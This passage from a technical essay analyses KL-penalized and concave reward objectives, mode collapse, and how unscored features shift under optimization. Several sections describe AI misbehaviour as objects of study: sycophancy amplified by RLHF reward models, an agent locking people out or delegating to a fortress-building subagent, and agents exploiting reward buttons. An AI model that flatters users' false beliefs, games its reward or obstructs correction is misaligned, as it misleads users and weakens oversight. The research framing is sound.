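Both results hold for the chatbot at β = 0.01, which gives every possible reply a positive probability but chooses a refund almost every time. Juneja and colleagues note in their appendix that the optimum concentrates near the best options as the temperature falls. The Gibbs formula guarantees an option only its base probability multiplied by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the best reward minus the option's own. For the voucher, that multiplier is 2 in a billion. Their theorem rules out collapse only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero,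 so it offers very little to someone who wants varied answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues stretch the term in the other direction by applying it to ties. If two correct answers earn the same reward and the base model gives one 100 times as often as the other, the optimum does too. Training therefore neither adds nor removes variety between the two answers.

In their main experiment with ties, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across KL weights from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single number, and most gave 1, which the base model already favoured. Under the log-odds rule, equal rewards should have left the ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged. The optimum therefore still favours 1, so any run that settled on 2 must have missed it.

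The team's remedy is to pick a good answer that is common under the base and adjust the reward of every other good answer by β times the difference in base log probability. This cancels the base's preference among good answers, so the optimum gives them all equal probability. Many of the adjusted runs produced 1s and 2s about equally often.

Training Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended conversation caused much milder collapse. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after one standard method and 3.88 after another, differences well within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while a measure of variety in wording rose.

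### When the model cannot represent the optimum

Dymetman suggests that collapse with tied rewards may happen because the network can't represent the filtered model. The optimum is then the policy that scores highest on the penalized objective among those the network can represent, and at low β a small gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety.

He illustrates the tradeoff with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers just as the filtered model does. Another is right 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the time. The more accurate policy gains 0.05 in reward but diverges from the base by about 0.78 nats more, so it scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064.

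Dymetman's experiment uses sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three, so there are 27 possible sequences. The nine whose first and last tokens match are valid. The base can use both earlier tokens when it chooses the last one, but the trained policy can use only the middle one, so it can't reliably copy the first token while also varying the middle one freely. With so few sequences, he could calculate every quantity exactly. He ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent from the base and repeated the experiment with eight randomly generated bases.

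At β = 0.02, the averages over the eight bases were:

| Measure | Trained policy | Best found for the same restricted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid sequences | 0.996 | not the target |
| Entropy in nats | 0.23 | not the target |
| Total variation distance from the filtered model | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| KL divergence of the filtered model from the policy | 5.86 | 0.95 |

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The figures in the last column come from two different policies, each trained to minimize the distance in its row. The policy with the low KL divergence produced valid sequences only 43% of the time, so staying close to the filtered model greatly reduced accuracy.

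In the run he describes in detail, the filtered model's entropy was about 2.0 nats. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them, and at β = 0.05 it put more than 99% on that same sequence.

Gradient ascent must have settled on a worse solution in that last step, since the restriction can't explain it. The restricted policy can divide its probability among all three repeating sequences and still be fully valid. This keeps it closer to the base than using one sequence does, so it scores higher under the objective at every positive β. Dymetman found a similar failure when he removed the restriction. At low β, training from the base still collapsed, although the policy could now represent the filtered model. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β substantially reduced the problem.

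### The pull of expected reward during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training can favour one of several equally good answers. They analyse gradient ascent on expected reward alone, for a policy that keeps one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities. An answer's advantage a(x) is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The log odds between two answers then change at the rate

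p(x) a(x) − p(y) a(y)

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.3. The average reward is 0.7, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.3. The log odds of the more common answer over the other rise at a rate of 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09 because the policy produces it more often, although it is no better.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning, which is a fair description of early training. The penalty in effect replaces each reward r(x) with r(x) − β ln(p(x)/p0(x)). If the common answer's odds have doubled since training began, a β of 0.001 lowers its adjusted reward by only 0.0007 relative to the rare one's, far less than an advantage of 0.3. The penalty can reverse the drift only once wrong answers have almost gone and the advantages have shrunk to about the size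 of the penalty's effect. By then, a real training run may have stopped sampling the rare answer and would get little signal to bring it back. This could be what happened to the models asked for a 1 or a 2.

But their stronger claim, that collapse is inevitable, doesn't extend to the penalized objective. Its only optimum is the Gibbs distribution, which gives equally good answers the same relative odds as the base does. Even without a penalty, the divergence is slower than the exponential growth they describe, because the leading answer's advantage falls to zero as its probability approaches 1.

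They also tested a grid with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for language models, concentrated on one region despite an entropy bonus. Their method, which divides each outcome's reward by how often the policy produces it, recovered all four.

### The values of β in use

GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as commonly used in language-model training, and their own runs went up to 0.1. The log-odds rule shows how much these values differ:

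| β | Change in odds from a reward gap of 0.1 | Reward gap that offsets base odds of a million to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.1 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | × 2.7 | 1.38 |
| 0.02 | × 148 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | × 22,000 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | × 3 × 10^43 | 0.014 |

At β = 0.001, a reward gap of about 0.014 is enough to make a one-in-a-million answer as common as the base model's most likely answer. Small errors in a reward model's scores can therefore determine which answer becomes the most common.

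The base still has some influence at this setting, because whole responses can differ enormously in probability. Suppose a fluent 200-token answer has a base log probability of −100, while a string of 200 random tokens has one of −2,400. The string would need 2.3 more reward to become as likely as the answer, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. A fluent but odd answer with a log probability of −130 would need only 0.03 more. The penalty therefore still excludes gibberish, but it does little to prevent unusual text that is merely unlikely under the base.

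Dymetman suggests choosing a target accuracy and calculating β from it. For an optimum that is right 90% of the time, β should be about 0.23 if the base is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. Both values are hundreds of times larger than 0.001. At 0.001, the exact optimum would almost always be right even on a problem that the base solves once in a billion attempts. But training would probably never sample a correct answer to such a problem, so it could not learn from one. The rule describes the exact optimum, and a trained model may fall well short of it.

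Some recipes drop the KL term. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers that recommend this for long chains of reasoning, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Yu and colleagues, who built the DAPO training system. Both groups argue that the penalty restricts the model unnecessarily. If there is no entropy bonus either, β is zero and even a tiny difference in reward outweighs any base odds. Among equally rewarded answers, the objective no longer favours one mixture over another, so the variety that remains depends on where training started, how it proceeded and when it stopped.

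## Does a concave objective over outcomes do the same job?

An entropy bonus reduces the gain from moving more probability to one option. A designer could instead give a feature of the options diminishing returns, which reduces the gain from pushing that feature further. Both methods make the objective concave, so each further step in the same direction adds no more than the last. But the entropy bonus is concave in the policy's probabilities, while diminishing returns are concave in the outcome, so the first method acts on the boundary of the set of probability distributions and the second on the boundary of the set of outcomes.

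Suppose a town uses a program to divide $10 million between roads and parks, where each option is a split of x million for roads and y million for parks. If the program maximizes 3x + 2y, every million moved from parks to roads adds 1 point, so roads get everything. If it maximizes 3 ln x + 2 ln y, the marginal value of money is 3/x points per million for roads and 2/y for parks, and each falls as spending on it rises. The score is highest when the two marginal values are equal, at $6 million for roads and $4 million for parks.

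The vertex theorem still applies, so the program does best by choosing the 6–4 split every time. Diminishing returns make randomizing worse. A coin toss between an 8–2 split and a 4–6 split spends the same amounts on average, but its average score is 7.68, compared with 8.15 for a certain 6–4 split. An entropy bonus, by contrast, rewards randomness. If the score is 3x + 2y, β is 1 and the program chooses among the eleven splits in whole millions, its policy is in the interior, yet it gives roads the whole budget 63% of the time.

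### The Inada condition

Diminishing returns don't always produce a balanced split:

| Score | Roads ($ million) | Parks ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3x + 2y | 10 | 0 |
| 3 ln x + 2 ln y | 6 | 4 |
| 3 ln(1 + x) + 2 ln(1 + y) | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 ln x + 0.2 ln y | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 ln(1 + x) + 0.2 ln(1 + y) | 10 | 0 |

The last score is concave, yet maximizing it gives parks nothing. When roads have all $10 million, their marginal value is 3/11, or about 0.27 points per million dollars. The marginal value of parks starts at only 0.2 points per million, so moving money from roads to parks would lower the score. Parks would get money only if the total budget exceeded $14 million, and with $20 million they would get $375,000.

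The last two scores have the same weights and differ only in the 1 inside the logarithms. Without the 1, the marginal value of parks is 0.2/y, which grows without limit as y approaches zero, so it is always worth moving some money to parks. Economists call the requirement of infinite marginal value at zero an Inada condition, after Ken-Ichi Inada. It keeps amounts above zero in the same way that the infinite slope of entropy at zero keeps probabilities above zero.

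The condition is sufficient for a positive share but not necessary, since 3 ln(1 + x) + 2 ln(1 + y) doesn't meet it and still gives parks $3.8 million. The condition also doesn't determine the size of the share. If the weight on ln y were 0.0003, parks would get about $1,000 of the $10 million, so the split would be inside the boundary but very close to it, as a policy can also be.

### A good missing from the score

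The town also needs flood defences. Suppose they are paid for from the same budget, but the designer leaves z, the millions spent on them, out of the score. Under 3 ln x + 2 ln y, roads still get 6 and parks 4, so flood defences get exactly 0. If they had $2 million last year, moving that money to roads and parks adds 1.12 points to the score, with no deduction for the lost flood defences.

A larger budget doesn't help flood defences. With $1 billion, the marginal value of roads and parks falls to 0.005 points per million dollars, but that of flood defences is still zero. Diminishing returns balance roads against parks because both appear in the formula, but would protect flood defences only if the designer added a term for them. Arbital describes a more extreme case, in which maximizing human safety drives human freedom to zero.

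Concavity makes no difference to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that unscored attributes fall to their minimum. The theorem allows any proxy utility (the score the robot maximizes) that is continuous and always rises with the attributes it includes, so the proxy can be concave or linear.

Their other assumptions are also broad. People's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint function, which must stay at or below zero, also rises with every attribute, so increasing one leaves less room to increase the others. The town's constraint function would be x + y + z − 10. Each attribute has a lower bound. The robot changes the world continuously from a starting state, and its proxy utility approaches the highest feasible value.

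### When an omission is costly

Reaching a floor isn't necessarily harmful, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a second theorem about when it is. For any level of utility, however low, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people below that level if the floor of an unscored attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for each level of utility, the feasible states that give people at least that much utility form a compact set. In this model, compact means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

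The condition fails when people regard two goods as perfect substitutes. Suppose residents care only about x + y, the budget fixes x + y at 10, and spending on parks, y, can become negative because the town can sell them. The program can then raise x and lower y without limit and leave no one worse off.

Diminishing returns in people's preferences remove this safe case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal utility to people divided by its marginal use of the constraint. They assume that utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, and that every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the constraint. Under these assumptions, they prove that the compactness condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero. As the robot moves resources to the scored attributes,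 each gain is worth less to people, while each loss elsewhere matters at least as much as the one before. Concavity in people's utility therefore makes it more harmful to omit an attribute from the proxy, and making the proxy concave doesn't prevent that harm.

The size of the loss still depends on how low utility falls when a service gets nothing. Suppose a program ignores the value of flood defences and so spends nothing on them. If residents value the three services at 3 ln x + 2 ln y + ln z, where z is flood defences, their utility is minus infinity. If they value them at 3 ln(1 + x) + 2 ln(1 + y) + ln(1 + z), they lose little, getting 9.06 out of a possible 9.32.

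Harm may also appear late. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content-recommendation example, users' total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting value, whichever two of the four attributes the designers score. The proxy would seem to work to someone who watched only the early stage. However, the theorems describe the end of a complete optimization, and a real system might stop while users are still better off. The paper's meta-review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, records a concern about how well the results apply to real settings.

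### Remedies for missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies that add something to the concave objective. Suppose residents value the services at 3 ln x + 2 ln y + ln z, and the town currently spends 2 on roads, 3 on parks and 5 on flood defences.

One remedy is to hold the unscored attributes constant. The program would leave flood defences at $5 million and spend $3 million on roads and $2 million on parks. Any gain in the score would then benefit the residents, because the unscored attributes would not have changed. It is hard, however, to make a robot preserve many attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to do this by limiting changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably.

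Another remedy lets people change the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing better than switching it off immediately, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an unscored attribute for a tiny gain in a scored one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from unscored attributes only what it uses to raise scored ones. If people always score the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small enough steps are guaranteed to help. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to how fast people respond, and must not obstruct their corrections.

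Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, people score only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. In the town, roads have the highest marginal value, at 1.5 points per million dollars, and flood defences have the lowest, at 0.2. Dividing their combined $7 million between them gives roads $5.25 million and flood defences $1.75 million, while parks stay at $3 million. Parks now have the highest marginal value, so the next step moves money to them. Repeating this leads to the best split for the residents, which is $5 million for roads, $3.33 million for parks and $1.67 million for flood defences.

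The proof assumes that people's utility is concave and the constraint is convex, which makes any state where no such trade helps the best state overall. It also assumes that people can compare the sensitivities of all the attributes at every step. People who could do that would already know much of what the original proxy left out.

### Concave functions of a single total

Suppose a program runs a paperclip factory, and its score is the logarithm of the number of paperclips. The logarithm always rises with the count, so the plan that is certain to make the most paperclips still scores highest. Diminishing returns on roads favored building parks too because the score included both. This score includes only paperclips, so nothing else in it becomes more worthwhile as the count grows.

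The logarithm does change how the program ranks gambles. Suppose it can either make a guaranteed million paperclips or toss a coin that yields either 3 million or 100,000. A program that scores the plain count chooses the coin, which gives 1.55 million on average. Under the logarithm, the coin is worth as much as a guaranteed 548,000, so the program takes the guaranteed million. If a third plan guarantees 10 million, both programs choose it.

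A program can be averse to risk without being moderate. Suppose the factory has a 99% chance of making a trillion paperclips and a 1% chance of making only one. To remove that risk, a program that maximizes the expected number of paperclips would give up to about 1% of the trillion, while one that maximizes the expected logarithm of that number would give up to about 24%. The second program therefore has more reason to spend heavily on guards and spare factories.

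The logarithm matters more when the objective also has a KL penalty, because the Gibbs formula depends on differences in reward. At β = 1, a logarithmic reward multiplies the odds of choosing a plan for one trillion paperclips over a plan for one million paperclips by a factor of one million. A reward equal to the paperclip count would multiply those odds by e raised to a power of about a trillion.

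### Capped and all-or-nothing scores

A cap removes the reward for making more than a fixed amount, but the agent in Arbital's cauldron story kept refilling even when its score was 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is the probability that the cauldron stays full. Raising that probability from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.0009, so the agent prefers any plan that does so, however extreme the plan is in other ways.

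The cap applies to the amount of water, but the agent still optimizes the probability of success. The expected score rises linearly with that probability. Applying a logarithm or any other increasing function to the score wouldn't help, because with only two possible scores, the agent ranks plans by their probability of success as long as success scores higher than failure.

Suppose the chance of failure starts at 0.1% and each extra helper halves it. After ten helpers, it is about one in a million, and an eleventh still improves the expected score. If the objective subtracts 0.0001 points per helper, the agent stops at three, because a fourth would add only about 0.00006 points. This penalty limits the number of helpers, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid an unpenalized precaution that people would dislike, such as locking everyone out of the workshop. A satisficer, which accepts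 any plan with a high enough chance of success, is a different design.

### Set-point objectives

A set-point objective penalizes too much of a feature as well as too little. The biological counterpart is homeostasis, as when a body keeps its temperature within a narrow range. In the post *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues for AI systems with several such goals and traces the proposal to his posts of 2017 and 2018. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, stress that maximizing a feature with a set point defeats the objective, because the feature leaves its target range.

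Suppose the town's score is −(x − 3)² − (y − 2)². The program spends $3 million on roads and $2 million on parks, because spending more on either would lower the score. The other $5 million can stay with flood defences. Under 3 ln x + 2 ln y, the program would have spent that money on roads and parks too.

But the new score doesn't favour flood defences either, because spending the $5 million on them scores the same as wasting it. If the targets were 8 for roads and 6 for parks, which would cost more than the budget, the program would choose 6 for roads and 4 for parks, and flood defences would again get nothing. Even with modest targets, if spare money could make the final cost of the roads more predictable, the squared penalty would give the program a reason to spend it that way, as with the widget-making AI that tried to reduce variance.

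A set-point score doesn't guarantee that every scored feature gets something. The squared penalty has a finite slope at zero, so it fails the Inada condition. If the targets are $8 million for roads and $1 million for parks, and the budget is $5 million, roads get all of it and parks get nothing. The score does protect roads and parks from excess, and it protects them from shortage to the extent that their targets are affordable and their penalties are strong enough.

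An agent with set-point goals might also delegate to a subagent that optimizes strongly. A commenter on *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* imagined an AI that turns to its other goals while such a subagent builds an impenetrable fortress around its paperclips. Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and said that understanding homeostasis is necessary for alignment but not sufficient.

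### Tests of concave and set-point rewards

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced benchmarks for agents that must handle bounded goals and diminishing returns. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose) simplified the tasks to text and numbers and tested two small language models from 2024 on them, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played ten episodes of 100 steps per task, with access to its full history of actions and rewards.

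In one task, the model chose how much to add to each of two quantities that also fluctuated at random. It earned 1 point for each unit it added, but lost 10 points per step for each unit of deviation once a quantity was more than 10 units from its target. In an easier version with one quantity, both models kept it near its target, but with two, they sometimes drove one far too high. By the end of one episode, GPT-4o mini was adding 325 units in a single step to a quantity already about 11,000 above its target. Under the reward formula, that step earned 325 points and lost about 110,000.

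Another task closely resembles the town's budget. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two running totals, and the reward was logarithmic in each, with a penalty for imbalance. In one episode, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave every unit to the first total from step 11 onward, and the totals finished at 1,076 and 154. Leaving aside the imbalance penalty, the 10 units at the last step earned about 0.9 points from the first total and would have earned about 6.3 from the second. An explicit hint about balance improved performance but didn't eliminate these failures.

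Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected these episodes to illustrate failures. They reported no overall failure rates, and some episodes went well throughout. The models only read the rewards as text and weren't trained on them, so the results don't test whether training on a concave reward works. One suggested explanation for the failures is that the models repeated their own earlier actions. Another is that their original training added rewards linearly and so favoured corner solutions, in which case training on concave rewards might help. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

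Training on a set-point reward can also fail if the agent can accumulate unlimited reward by repeatedly creating a need and relieving it. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) defines homeostatic reinforcement learning in a way that prevents this. The reward at each step is proportional to the fall in a drive, such as the distance between the agent's internal state and its set point, so a rise in the drive followed by an equal fall earns nothing overall.

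Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, used this kind of reward to train agents in small grid worlds with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the main task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each started at 0.5 and could grow at every step. The drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75. Metoyer proved that no policy could earn more than 0.75 from relieving needs, even with an extra button that reset them all to zero.

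The agent learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button but in only 2 of 80 with it, and the policies trained with the button stayed close to uniformly random. Failing the task was not optimal, because an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 in total, while Metoyer found a successful route worth at least 1.46 in each of the 200 layouts he checked. On the best route he found in each layout, the agent pressed the button once or twice and then completed the task.

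Some agents without the button failed to balance their needs. When needs grew quickly, the agents from nine runs repeatedly dropped and picked up the key, relieving one need while the other two rose to their maximum. Their average total return was −0.94, although a successful route could earn at least 0.97 in every layout checked.

Penalizing button presses helped only when the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs learned the task, while all 20 did with a penalty of 0.1.

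## What happens to features the reward does not score?

The town's concave objective had no term for flood defences, so they got exactly zero. A KL penalty has no term for them either, but it measures changes in the probability of whole options, including all their features, so changing an unscored feature can still increase the penalty. How much this protects the feature depends on how it relates to the reward under the base distribution.

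### Options with the same reward

Suppose the shop's chatbot can now write thousands of different replies, and customers rate each reply 1 if it helps and 0 if it doesn't. Under the base, 20% of replies are helpful. Long replies make up 60% of the helpful ones and 20% of the unhelpful ones. Helpful and unhelpful replies are equally likely to greet the customer by name, with a 30% chance in each case. The ratings depend only on helpfulness, so length and greetings are unscored features.

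The Gibbs formula multiplies the probability of every helpful reply by the same number. Helpful replies therefore gain probability as a group, but each keeps its old share of the group. The same holds for any reward. Let P0(c) be the base's total probability of options with reward c, and let P*(c) be the same total under the Gibbs policy. Every option x with reward c has

p*(x) = p0(x) exp( c/β ) / Z

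Adding up these options gives

P*(c) = P0(c) exp( c/β ) / Z

Dividing the first line by the second cancels both the exponential and Z:

p*(x) / P*(c) = p0(x) / P0(c)

The left side is the probability of x among options with reward c under the new policy, and the right side is the same probability under the base. The optimal policy therefore differs from the base only in how often each reward level occurs. GX-Chen and colleagues' rule for ties is this result applied to a pair of equally rewarded answers.

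| Share of replies | Base | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 20% | 64.9% | 99.98% |
| Long | 28% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Greet by name | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The frequency of greetings doesn't change, because they are equally common at both reward levels. Long replies become more common, but never more common than they already were among helpful replies. Without the penalty, any policy that gives only helpful replies would be optimal, whether all of them were long or none were.

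Another way to see this is to split the divergence into two parts:

KL(p‖p0) = KL(P‖P0) + Σ P(c) × (divergence from the base among options with reward c)

Expected reward depends only on P, the distribution of rewards. Any change in the relative probabilities of equally rewarded options therefore adds to the second part of the divergence without raising expected reward. If the chatbot at β = 0.5 made all its helpful replies long, its average rating would stay at 0.649, but its divergence would rise by 0.33 nats and its objective would fall by about 0.17.

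### Other methods with the same property

Since the exponential cancels in the proof, any other function of the reward would too. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, define a class of policies that multiply the base by a non-decreasing function of the reward. The class includes the Gibbs policy and best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the base and returns the one with the highest reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, assumes that best-of-n and the base have the same distribution of outputs at each reward level. This holds whenever best-of-n breaks ties at random.

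The result also covers training that rewards success within several attempts. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. They prove that its KL-penalized optimum is a Gibbs policy with a different temperature for each problem:

effective β = β / ( k (1 − p)^(k−1) )

Here p is the optimum's own success rate on that problem. At β = 0.5, moving from one attempt to four lowers that rate from 88% to 61% on a problem that the base solves half the time. On a problem that the base solves 1% of the time, the same change raises it from 7% to 24%. In both cases, correct answers keep their base proportions relative to each other, so a method that is rare among the base's correct answers stays equally rare among the optimum's.

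### Features that move with the reward

Let m(c) be the base's average of an unscored feature among options with reward c, and let P*(c) be the optimum's probability of reward c. The optimum's average of the feature is the sum of P*(c) × m(c), so it lies between the lowest and highest values of m(c). If the feature is independent of the reward under the base, its distribution does not change. Otherwise the distribution usually changes, even though the feature does not appear in the objective.

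Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact size of the move for any bounded feature g:

new average − base average = Cov( g, exp( r/β ) ) / Z

The covariance is computed under the base. When β is large, the right side is close to Cov(g, r)/β. For the chatbot's long replies, this approximation predicts 29.3% at β = 5, close to the exact figure of 29.4%. It is less accurate at β = 0.5, where it predicts 41% and the exact figure is 46%.

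The exact formula contains an exponential, so a few very high rewards can outweigh many lower ones. Suppose a customer holds a mistaken belief, and half the base model's replies agree with it while half correct it. Corrections always earn 0.1. Agreement usually earns 0, but earns 1 in one case out of a hundred, for an average of 0.01. At β = 1, agreement's share of replies falls slightly, from 50% to 47.9%. At β = 0.1, it rises to 98.8%. A small trial at high β would therefore be a misleading guide to what happens at low β.

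Shapira and colleagues apply their formula to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Developers don't intend to reward it, but they often train a reward model to predict human preferences from comparisons between answers. If people tend to prefer agreement, the model will give it higher scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly distinguishes raters' errors that average out across many comparisons from systematic shifts in their judgments, which can persist into the trained model.

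Shapira and colleagues added a user's false belief to each of a set of factual questions to measure how often agreement scores higher than correction. They had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

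The 128 answers were generated with instructions to agree or correct, so they weren't an ordinary sample from the base model, and the measured gap only approximates the one in the formula. It still predicted the direction of the change. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from, but this comparison pooled all the prompts, so it didn't test whether the gap predicts the direction of change under training.

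The paper also suggests that a base model that rarely agrees with false beliefs will barely change, which is true at moderate β but not at every β. The paper's reason is that the shift is proportional to the share of agreeing answers times the share of correcting ones. But optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the two groups' average values of exp(r/β). If every agreeing answer scores 0.7 more than every correcting one, agreement rises from 0.1% of answers to 52% at β = 0.1.

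A designer who knows about such a feature can keep its frequency from changing by scoring it. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting β times the logarithm of that ratio from the reward of each agreeing answer keeps agreement at its base rate, with the smallest possible divergence from the uncorrected optimum. If agreement would fall anyway, no correction is needed. For the chatbot's long replies at β = 0.5, the deduction would be 0.39 points. The share of long replies would stay at 28%, while the share of helpful replies would fall from 65% to 58%. The correction needs a detector for the feature, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

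### The Gaussian case

A bell-shaped base shows how far an unscored feature can travel. Suppose the delivery company's program chooses among complete driving plans, and its base imitates human drivers. Let x be a list of features, such as parcels delivered and hard stops, with a Gaussian distribution under the base. Its average is μ, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records each feature's variance and how the features vary together. The reward is linear, r(x) = w·x, where w lists the weight on each feature. The Gibbs policy's density is then proportional to

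exp( −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + w·x/β )

Completing the square turns this into another Gaussian:

exp( −½ (x − μ − Σw/β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ − Σw/β) )

apart from a constant factor. The average has moved by Σw/β, the covariances multiplied by the reward weights and divided by β. The covariance matrix is the same as before, so every feature keeps its spread.

Suppose parcels and hard stops are each measured in standard deviations, so that each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The program earns one point per standard deviation of parcels and nothing for hard stops. At β = 0.25, parcels rise by 1/0.25 = 4 standard deviations and hard stops by 0.6/0.25 = 2.4. If human drivers average 50 parcels with a standard deviation of 5, and 10 hard stops with a standard deviation of 4, the program averages 70 parcels and 19.6 hard stops.

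Human drivers would deliver 70 parcels or more on about one day in 32,000, and would make 19.6 hard stops or more on about one day in 120. The program reaches each of these levels on about half its days. Its daily totals vary as much as the drivers' did, so checking only the variation would not reveal the change.

The invariance result explains why average hard stops rise by 2.4 standard deviations. On days when the program delivers 70 parcels, it averages 19.6 hard stops with a standard deviation of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, the same as human drivers on their rare 70-parcel days. The program drives no more harshly than people do at that level of output, but they hardly ever reach that level. If parcels and hard stops were uncorrelated, average hard stops would have stayed at 10.

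The shift grows without limit as β falls. At β = 0.001, the formula gives a shift of 1,000 standard deviations for parcels and 10 for a feature with a correlation of 0.01. The formula stops being realistic long before that, because real features have limits and a bell curve fitted to ordinary days is unreliable for such extreme ones. A designer who caps the divergence instead of fixing β would get a smaller shift than at β = 0.25 if the cap were below 8 nats, the divergence at that β.

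### One scored share out of a hundred

Features can also compete for a fixed total. Suppose a program divides a town's budget among 100 services and is rewarded only for the share that goes to roads. With no penalty, it gives roads everything. With a KL penalty and a uniform base over all possible divisions, it gives each of the other services something. This is our own calculation, not a published result, so we show the steps here.

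Let t be the remainder, the fraction of the budget left for the other 99 services. Under the uniform base, the density of t is proportional to t^98, because a larger remainder leaves more ways to divide it. The reward is 1 − t, so the Gibbs policy multiplies this density by exp((1 − t)/β). The part that doesn't depend on t is a constant, which leaves a density proportional to

t^98 exp( −t/β ), for t between 0 and 1

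Under the optimum, the remainder follows a Gamma distribution with shape 99 and scale β, cut off at 1. Without the cut-off, its average would be 99β, and the cut-off hardly matters when 99β is well below 1. The reward doesn't depend on how the remainder is divided, so the optimum divides it as the base does, equally on average. Each unscored service therefore averages about β of the budget, compared with 0.01 under the base.

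At β = 0.001, roads get about 90% of the budget and each other service gets a tenth of its usual amount. At β = 0.0001, each other service gets a hundredth of its usual amount. At β = 0.01, the cut-off does matter, and the exact average is about 0.0093 instead of 0.01.

An average share of β is more than the zero that flood defences got under a concave objective, but whether it is enough depends on how much a service needs. When the cut-off is negligible, the 99 shares behave like independent exponential variables, each with an average of β. If a service stops working below 0.001 of the budget, about 9 of the 99 fail under the base. At β = 0.001, about 63 fail, even though the optimum is in the interior and no service gets exactly nothing.

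### What a uniform base treats as normal

Some services were failing under the uniform base before any optimization, because dividing a budget at random produces uneven shares. With 100 shares, the smallest averages 0.01% of the budget and the largest about 5%.

The same thing happens with independent features. Suppose an option has 100 features, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each feature has a 98% chance of falling between 0.01 and 0.99, but the chance that all 100 do is 0.98^100, or about 13%. With 1,000 features, that chance is about 2 in a billion, and an average of 20 features lie within 0.01 of a limit. The possible options form a cube with one dimension per feature, and in high dimensions nearly all of a cube's volume is close to its boundary, so a typical random option is extreme in at least a few respects.

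An entropy bonus is a KL penalty toward a uniform base distribution. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces Soft Q-Learning and Soft Actor-Critic to this equivalence. An entropy bonus keeps unscored features from being driven to one particular extreme, but it returns them to what is typical among all physical possibilities, which can be very different from what is normal for people.

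A program that runs a house might earn reward only for clean floors. Suppose it also controls 100 other settings, such as the thermostat and the oven, none of which affects the floors. Under an entropy bonus, it draws each one uniformly from its full range. If the thermostat runs from 5 to 35 °C, the program sets it between 18 and 22 °C only 13% of the time. If residents find half of each setting's range acceptable, the chance that all 100 settings are acceptable at once is about 1 in 10^30. The unacceptable settings result from the uniform draw and earn the program no extra reward.

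Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the variable used. Consider a 100 km trip that the van can make at any constant speed between 20 and 180 km/h. If the designer draws the speed uniformly, half the trips are faster than 100 km/h. If the designer draws the travel time uniformly over the same range of trips, half are slower than 36 km/h. The designer has no reason based on the van or the road to choose one variable over the other.

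### What a human-like base treats as normal

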